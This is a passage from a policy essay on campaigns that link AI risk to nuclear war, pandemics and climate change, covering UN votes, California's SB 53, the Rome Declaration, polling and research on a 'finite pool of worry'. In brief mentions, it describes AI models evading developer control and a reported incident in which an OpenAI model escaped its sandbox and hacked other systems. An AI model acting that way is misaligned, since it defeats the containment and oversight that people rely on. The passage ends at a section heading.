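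The two governments were slow to build on the sentence. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but no talks had followed by May 2026. That month, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let experts work out the details. That November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Their agreement covers more uses of AI than the earlier sentence, but human involvement is a weaker standard than human control.

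In 2023, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 includes a policy statement that sets a standard but does not cut off funds.

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). None of the six has nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,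 Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

In the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. They also urged nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

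RSIS lists the reasons governments gave for withholding support. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The text mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as help with verification. Pakistan complained that the text left out dangers beyond command systems. The use of AI to hunt submarines would be one such danger.

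### Weapons clauses in AI safety laws

American states have used the link to define the purpose of their AI laws. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

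New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a similar weapons clause and a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

These clauses avoid the difficulty the senator faced in the first section, because legislators can support them without taking a position on nuclear arsenals. A legislator who wants more American warheads can still vote to make AI companies assess whether their models would help a terrorist build one.

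### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people met for three days at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo and in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war together. The Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War and IPPNW, a physicians' group against nuclear war, initiated the meeting (Peace and Health Blog, *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons*, 2026). Participants included nuclear researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). The organizers argued that people could no longer understand or govern the two challenges "in isolation".

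*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that over a dozen Nobel laureates signed the resulting Rome Declaration. Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026) reports more than 200 signers in total, but that may be the number of participants. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege signed, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Both have won the Nobel Peace Prize. AI company staff attended the meeting, but that doesn't mean their employers endorsed the text.

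Some demands in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), follow directly from the shared cause. The signers want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and they want nuclear states to check how vulnerable their forces are to manipulation by AI. On AI alone, they say that nobody should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and halt it, and that governments and companies should set up the verification and testing that a coordinated slowdown would need. They also ask for negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons completely within a fixed time.

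Some of the nuclear demands would also reduce the danger from AI. If states lowered their alert levels and gave leaders longer to decide, a mistaken computer warning would be less likely to end in a launch, whatever the rules on software. Complete elimination would reduce the danger further, but the senator and anyone else who believes that nuclear weapons keep the peace would not support it. The laureates' previous assembly, held in Chicago in 2025, asked for human control over AI-linked nuclear decisions, according to UChicago News. The Rome text added a program for AI development in general, which makes it a multi-issue agenda as well as a shared-cause link.

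The declaration has had little visible effect on the states with nuclear weapons. Clarke quoted Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called it "a useful starting point" whose value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. The countries that made the call have no nuclear command systems of their own.

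### Why this could be the strongest kind of link

The argument for shared-cause links depends on AI making the other catastrophe more likely or worse. For nuclear war, the mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured their net effect, and the same software might prevent some false alarms. The argument can still hold if only some uses of AI are dangerous, because a rule that humans must decide on launches would still allow the helpful uses.

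It also assumes that some measure can reduce the added danger. DNA screening and tests of whether AI models help with weapons are good candidates. Human control of launches is a weaker one, because AI could still give bad advice and threaten second-strike forces.

People who fear the other catastrophe must also be able to support the measure without accepting more ambitious claims about AI. This is the clearest advantage of a shared cause over a list of threats. Someone who thinks extinction risk from AI is science fiction has no reason to sign the 2023 extinction statement, which ranked that risk with nuclear war, but can still want a human to decide whether to launch a missile. Biden and Xi agreed on human control without having to agree on how dangerous AI is in general.

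Finally, people must be able to support the measure without agreeing on everything else about AI or the other danger. Campaigners have more control over this condition than any other, but the Rome signers failed to meet it when they called for a slowdown in AI and the abolition of nuclear weapons in the same text. A measure that meets all these conditions can win people whom a message about AI alone would not reach, while giving others little reason to withdraw their support.

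### Narrow rules

Critics who accept all of this can still reply that the resulting rules are too narrow. A ban on automated launches would not stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control and doing harm in some other way. After passing one, legislators might also conclude that they had dealt with AI.

SB 53 is the strongest evidence that measures against AI-enabled weapons can also help with loss of control, since its definition of catastrophic risk covers both. The same duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents apply to both, and protecting a model from theft keeps it from terrorists as well as from reckless developers. But SB 53 covers loss of control only because its drafters included it separately from weapons. The Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons created no inspectors or reporting duties that could later be used for other AI risks.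 It does help in one respect, because an AI system that nobody controls would be far more dangerous if it could launch missiles.

### Importing a deadlock

Nuclear diplomacy is in poor shape, and AI rules that depend on it could stall too. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Iran's nuclear program was the main obstacle at the end, but negotiators had already dropped a reference to human control over nuclear weapons from the draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

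Three votes that the General Assembly held on the same day in December 2025 allow a rough comparison.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military uses of AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| The treaty banning nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |

The resolution on nuclear command received 49 fewer votes than the one on military AI, and almost the same number as the ban treaty. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, even though both say they keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The nuclear subject may not explain the whole difference, because the military AI resolution mainly arranged further discussion, while the nuclear command resolution made a demand of particular states.

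AI diplomacy also stalls when nuclear weapons are not involved. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and the main question is still whether new rules are needed. In November 2026 they agreed to keep talking, after opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States also voted against the general resolution on military AI. Klare quotes its delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

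Linking AI to nuclear weapons may even have made nuclear talks between the United States and China easier. GZERO Media reported that China had resisted such talks for months before it agreed to the sentence in Lima. Before the May 2026 summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that the two presidents could still make progress by telling each other how they thought AI might escalate a crisis. After the summit, Trump said he had raised "denuclearization", but China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his account, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

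The pattern suggests that nuclear powers will accept a modest rule about AI more readily than a rule combined with a call to disarm. The UN resolution did not call for disarmament directly, but it uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times. Sponsors who wanted the nuclear powers' votes could try leaving the phrase out, but that might not be enough, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a different reason for voting no.

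### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons mislead?

*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race. It proposes nuclear winter as a better model. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail, and the harm would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. The essay describes AI-powered disinformation and growing polarization as the start of a similar process.

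Its examples come from a time when AI was much weaker. By July 2026, frontier AI employees were warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", which makes a sudden change harder to dismiss. The warning about all-or-nothing thinking still matters, because a government that sees AI as the next atomic bomb may decide it must be the first to build it.

Defenders of a shared-cause link can accept the essay's criticism, because their argument doesn't require AI to resemble a bomb. The nuclear-winter comparison even fits their argument, since it treats AI as something that disturbs other systems, including nuclear command. But campaigners often claim a resemblance as well. The Rome signers explained how AI could erode human judgment in a nuclear crisis, but they also called the AI race "equally dangerous" and described AI as an arena of competition "like nuclear weapons before it".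 Readers can accept the explanation without accepting the comparison, and they have good reason to be careful with the comparison when they choose remedies. Inspectors can count missiles and measure stocks of uranium, but a thief can copy an AI model without anything going missing.

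## Naming AI beside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

The 2023 statement on extinction risk links AI to other threats only by listing them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the one-sentence statement on May 30, 2023, calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but no leaders from Meta did.

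The signers wanted to make the subject respectable. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". Naming pandemics and nuclear war helped because serious people already discussed them. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also drew a lesson from each, and neither lesson requires AI to be as dangerous as nuclear war. He argued that governments should prepare for AI early because the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear risk.

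However, "alongside" was soon taken to mean "equal to". The press release's headline put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's report in The New York Times described it as "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Other critics complained that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing.

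Political leaders were more receptive. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the sentence to the European Parliament that September, and British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in a speech in October. The wider public showed less interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. Search data are a rough guide to what people care about, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, but they show no sign that the statement started a popular movement.

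The statement does not mention climate change. The press release gives no reason for this, although it mentions that climate scientists signed. Whatever the reason, the omission kept the statement away from a subject that divides American voters by party.

### Lists that include climate change

On February 15, 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute released a letter about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI" (The Elders, 2024). The Elders is a group of former leaders and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded, and the institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Duncan (2024) reported in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* that more than 130 political figures, celebrities, entrepreneurs and investors had signed the letter, including former British prime minister Gordon Brown.

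The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* treats AI as the least certain of its four threats. It describes the other three as already visible, in a changing climate, a pandemic that killed millions and open talk of using nuclear weapons, but says of AI only that "we do not yet know how significant" its risks will be. The letter asks for money for clean energy, new arms control talks, a pandemic treaty and the beginnings of global AI governance. It is a multi-issue agenda rather than a policy package, because signers had to endorse all four requests but governments could act on any one alone.

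The institute's website shows 2,672 signatures for this letter, 31,810 for the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and 134,015 for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The two texts about AI alone have about 12 and 50 times as many signatures as the Elders' letter. Signatures record something people did, unlike poll answers, but these counts are a poor test of linking because the three texts came out in different years, with different publicity, and the Elders' letter was aimed at heads of government. A short demand is also easier to support than a page about the qualities of good leadership.

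The best-known list is probably the one behind the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets each year to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) covers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. The previous year's setting was 89 seconds. Because the Clock combines all these threats into a single number, it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the change.

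The accompanying text goes beyond listing the threats and presents AI as a shared cause. The Bulletin's experts warn that AI could help design new pathogens and that disinformation made with AI could undermine the public debate needed to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) adds that AI will "likely remain an important obstacle" in that respect.

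Their political demands are harder to combine. The experts criticize the Trump administration for revoking an earlier order on AI safety, and they ask Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy". A Republican who wants stricter AI rules but supports the president's energy policy would agree with only part of this short statement. The recommendations on AI are fairly modest, consisting of measures against AI-assisted biological threats and talks among the United States, Russia and China about military uses.

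### Borrowed seriousness and unwelcome comparisons

Listing AI beside nuclear war may lead people to take AI more seriously, but it may also lead them to compare the two and conclude that AI matters less. Psychologists call the first effect assimilation and the second contrast, and the same reminder can produce both. In a German experiment published in 1992, Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless had students think about a politician involved in a scandal. The students then trusted politicians in general less, but trusted other individual politicians more. He served as an example when they judged politicians as a group, but as a standard of comparison when they judged individual colleagues, who seemed honest beside him.

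If the same effect holds for AI, readers who accept it as a "societal-scale risk" should take it more seriously after seeing the list, while readers who doubt that it belongs there will compare it with nuclear war and see it as minor. Lists would then be most useful with people who are already half convinced. But the experiment was about politicians, so applying the result to AI is a guess.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* points out that readers may interpret "alongside" in the 2023 statement differently. Some may take it to mean that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war. Others may take it to mean that AI is in roughly the same class, or merely that it deserves a place in a broad portfolio of risks, and a person could accept this last claim while rejecting the first.

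Readers also treat lists as rankings when their makers intended something else. In October 2026, The Lancet published a commission's list of 17 health threats. The commission put malicious use of AI and nuclear war in their own tier because they could cause extinction, and put climate change and natural pandemics in the tier below. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the researchers also estimated how many years of healthy life policy could save by 2100. Obesity is the largest threat by that measure, at 23.1 billion years. A Chinese news article, *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (凤凰网, 2026), gives about 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict.

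The article's title means "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity". The figures don't support that, because they measure lost health, not the probability of extinction, and the article reports that the commission thought both disasters unlikely. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the commission's odds of extinction from AI by 2100 to a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI specialists put them at 3%, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put them at 0.4%. The commission's report could help supporters of AI regulation argue that AI belongs in the top tier with nuclear war, or help opponents argue that governments should deal with obesity first.

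### What the polls measured

Several pollsters have quoted the 2023 statement word for word and asked people whether they agree with it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard and compared the result with two earlier surveys. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had polled US adults within days of the statement's release.

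| Date | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | US adults (Rethink Priorities) | 59% |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters (YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute) | 70% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |
| March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard book event, before it began | 93% |

The two national polls show majority support, though 26% disagreed in the first. The Harvard figures mainly show how much the answer depends on who is asked. The 89 people had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, and 96% of them agreed by the end. These figures are weak evidence of how opinion has changed since 2023.

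These people all read the same sentence, which mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, so the polls can't show whether those words raised agreement, lowered it or made no difference. The sentence also makes it hard to tell what people were agreeing with. Someone who is very worried about nuclear war and has never thought about AI might say yes because the sentence mentions nuclear war.

Rethink Priorities examined the effect of the list more directly by asking people to explain their answers. It recruited another 1,101 Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and did not weight the sample to match the population. The most common reason, given by 36% of the 342 people who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Many of them objected to the comparison itself, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it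 was not a threat yet.

That looks like a contrast effect, but a limited one. Thirty-six percent of 342 is about 123 people, or 11% of all respondents. Some of them would presumably have disagreed with a statement about AI alone. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the real reasons for their answers, and that someone who thinks AI is less serious than nuclear war could still support action on AI.

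Climate change came up particularly often in these comments, although it was not in the statement. Respondents ranked AI against it unprompted, so removing pandemics and nuclear war from the statement would not have stopped them. Adding climate change might have satisfied some respondents, or it might have given others a stronger competing priority to cite. Younger respondents were more likely to say that other problems came first (43.3%, against 27.8% of older ones), which could matter to campaigners who expect young people to support them. Rethink Priorities found this difference while exploring the data and wants a larger study to confirm it.

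When people rank problems themselves, they put AI low on the list. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Earlier polling in Britain by Rethink Priorities found much less concern about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. These findings are compatible with the 59% and 70%, because a voter can agree that AI should be a priority when a pollster suggests it but never think of it unprompted.

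The Seismic survey also identified a group that might welcome seeing AI named alongside other threats. These "World Guardians" are fairly affluent, slightly older, socially progressive people who vote and sign petitions. They worry about climate change more than average and expect AI to make it worse. Sixty percent think there is too little AI regulation, the highest share of any group identified. In this group, concern about the climate goes with concern about AI, while some of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave climate concern as a reason to dismiss AI risk. The World Guardians' responses fit badly with the idea of a finite pool of worry, but neither survey establishes causation.

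### The experiment that would settle it

A randomized experiment on the 2023 statement would need eight versions to measure the effect of naming other threats beside AI. One would mention only AI, and the others would add pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, singly and in every combination. Everything else would stay the same, including any signers' names, because Hinton's signature may persuade more people than the mention of a pandemic.

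All participants should answer the same questions about specific policies and about where AI ranks among national problems. Agreement with the statement can't be the outcome measure, because the eight versions say different things. Offering participants the chance to sign a petition or write to a legislator would then show whether any were willing to act.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 60% of people support mandatory testing of AI models, and half of 1,000 participants see a version that mentions nuclear war while the other half see one that does not. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly 9 percentage points, but it would probably miss anything much smaller, and a few added words are unlikely to move opinion that far. With 8,000 participants, the detectable difference falls to about 3 points. Testing whether mentioning climate change attracts Democrats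 and repels Republicans is harder. Even with 8,000 participants split evenly between the parties, the effects on Democrats and Republicans would have to differ by about 6 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

In its study of people who disagreed with the 2023 statement, Rethink Priorities proposed testing messages with and without other priorities. No published experiment appears to have done this for the statement, so the claim that listing AI with other threats helps AI safety and the claim that it provokes a backlash both rest on indirect evidence.

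### Extinction against jobs, children and a real incident

There is more evidence on how extinction compares with other messages about AI. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

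This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether those messages persuade them. The usual simple score is the number of times people pick a message as most compelling minus the number of times they pick it as least compelling. Each question adds one pick of each kind, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero. Even if every message persuaded most people to support regulation, some would have negative scores. The test also had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show that any message changed anyone's mind.

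Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's average. The mental health theme, for example, scored poorly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist, and would have averaged zero without it. Other extinction messages might have scored better, but a complete reversal is unlikely because the results were poor across so many groups.

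Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This is the test's most relevant result for linking, because it suggests that people are more easily persuaded by a concrete danger that AI contributes to than by extinction in general, which fits the previous section's case for shared-cause links. But the researchers thought worries about world security at the time had probably raised the scores, and they did not test a list of threats.

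Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they acted. Staff of the Seismic Foundation wrote the paper with colleagues from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Its acknowledgments do not name a funder. Trippenbach and colleagues favor campaigning on everyday harms, so the result suits their argument, but they published their method and were open about its limits.

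Focus groups in the summer of 2026 produced a less discouraging result for catastrophic risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement, so the result is a reason to doubt that famous signatures would win over conservatives now.

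For August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, known as the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future catastrophes seem plausible. Describing a real incident may therefore convey the danger of AI, as campaigners in 2023 tried to do by naming pandemics and nuclear war, but without inviting anyone to compare AI with either.

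This evidence is weaker than the October survey. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or say who paid for the work, and focus groups are usually too small to represent the public. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some skeptics by itself.

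The groups discussed policy, which the October survey left out. In July, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures in the final script included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific rules like these to "more regulation" in general. If larger studies find the same, campaigners could ask voters to support a testing law without first convincing them that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war or could cause extinction. They would still need those voters to care enough to call a senator about it, which Engagious did not measure.

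## Whether threats compete for worry and attention

Linking AI to another threat could backfire even among people who take both seriously, if worrying about one makes them worry less about the other. This dilution argument has three premises: people have a limited supply of concern, the second threat draws on the same supply as AI, and governments do less about a threat when people are less concerned about it. The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, if the second threat takes people's minds off sport instead of AI, their concern about AI won't fall.

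"Concern" can mean worry, which is an emotion, or attention, which is what people think, read and talk about. Legislators' time and campaigners' money are different because they are limited however people feel. A committee that spends a morning on pandemics can't spend the same morning on AI, and a donor can't give the same dollar to both causes. Most of the research covers worry and attention, so campaigners can't use it to judge whether linking AI to other threats would lose them hearings, grants or a place on a summit's agenda.

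### A limited supply of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) applied the finite pool of worry to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, where she warned that frightening people about global warming might make them less concerned about other risks. The Association for Psychological Science credits the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the term.

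Weber's main evidence came from an experiment with Argentine farmers. The farmers read two scenarios about choosing and growing crops, and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. The second scenario added a forecast of a bad growing season. The farmers then worried more about the climate but less about politics, although the political situation was the same in both scenarios.

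That fits a limited supply of worry, but also the contrast effect from the previous section. Politics may have looked less serious beside a bad harvest, so the farmers may have lowered their ratings without feeling any less worried.

Larger surveys show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Climate Policy's *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (2020) describes an analysis of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, which found that concern about climate change fell when unemployment rose. The researchers attributed this to the finite pool of worry. But people who fear for their jobs may also play down climate change because they dislike policies that might raise their bills.

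The competition can also run in only one direction. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Sotis, 2023) modelled public worries in 31 European countries from 2012 to 2019, using equations that ecologists developed for predators and prey. In these equations, the level of one worry can speed up or slow the growth of another. Concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy, but concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment. The surveys did not cover AI, but if worry about AI behaves like worry about the environment, campaigners should be more careful about linking it to jobs and prices than to other distant dangers.

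### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 was a natural experiment because it was frightening, arrived suddenly, and had causes unrelated to climate politics. If people have a limited capacity for worry, they should have become less worried about the climate as the virus spread.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested whether threats compete for worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), used about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 grew, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. The early version's supplementary tables show that on days with more COVID-19 cases, people thought about the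 climate slightly less and worried about it slightly more.

In a separate sample of about 5,000 Americans, those who worried more about COVID-19 also worried more about the climate. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because some people worry about everything. But people also tended to report more worry about the climate when their own worry about the virus increased.

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. The survey used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

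By contrast, Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, who analyzed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, took this as support for the finite pool of worry.

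*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeated the analysis with nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It used three lexicons (lists of words scored for the emotions they express) and adjusted for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again fell when the pandemic worsened. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, so even if worry was displaced, it seems to have recovered.

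### Why surveys and tweets disagree

Both kinds of study found that attention to climate change fell early in the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate change as the virus spread in spring 2020.

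Some of the fall in Britain was inevitable, because tweets about the pandemic reduced the share left for every other subject. But tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total. If they had displaced all other subjects equally, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Even if the pandemic's true share was ten times as large, because many tweets about it used other words, the climate share would still have been about 0.123%. Climate change therefore lost far more than a proportional share of attention. Lockdowns had also ended the big climate marches of 2019, so some of the loss may have come from a lack of events to discuss.

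The disagreement is about worry, and it arises largely because surveys and analyses of climate tweets count different people. A survey also reaches people who have stopped tweeting about the climate. In a made-up example, 100 people tweet about climate change, 40 of them fearfully. When the pandemic arrives, 20 of the fearful ones switch to tweeting about the virus. Only 20 of the remaining 80 climate tweeters are fearful, so the fearful share falls from 40% to 25% even though nobody has become less worried about the climate.

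Surveys have the opposite weakness, because a question about climate change reminds people of it, and they may then report a settled opinion instead of what they have been feeling that week. Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change was real and serious, which measures belief more than emotion, and suggested that future studies measure feelings more directly. The most reasonable reading is that the pandemic drew people's attention away from climate change but did not change the opinions they gave when asked.

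That is only partly reassuring for AI. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry after years of familiarity. Most people have had much less time to form a view on AI risk, so another threat might displace their concern about it more easily.

### Does less concern mean less policy?

Weber argued that worry drives people to protect themselves. She also described a "single action bias", a tendency to do one thing about a danger and then stop. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they sold their crops, or lobbied the government, but hardly any did more than one. If people treat linked threats as one danger, someone alarmed by a message about AI and nuclear war might sign a disarmament petition and feel they had dealt with both.

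People who worry more about a threat tend to be more supportive of policy to address it. *Credible Threat* found that people who saw a pandemic or climate change as more threatening were more willing to have the government fund research on reducing that risk, even after allowing for their politics. This correlation doesn't show that raising worry would raise support.

Attention is a poorer guide to what governments do. In July 2020, while people were posting far less about the climate, European Union leaders agreed that 30% of spending from the EU's next long-term budget and its pandemic recovery fund should go to climate goals. They might have spent more if voters had been paying attention. AI policy may depend more on public attention, because governments already had climate plans and departments to carry them out, whereas many AI policies are not yet on the agenda.

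### Extinction and present harms

Within AI, the dilution argument is usually that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial described narratives about existential risk as "fearmongering", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial. Britain's House of Lords later also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes.

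Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies bury present problems under potential future ones, whereas tobacco executives in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then draws effort away from present harms. The paper doubts the first step, because the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

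Others deny that the two concerns are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI already does to society could make other existential risks worse. If so, a regulator who works on those harms is also addressing existential risk.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

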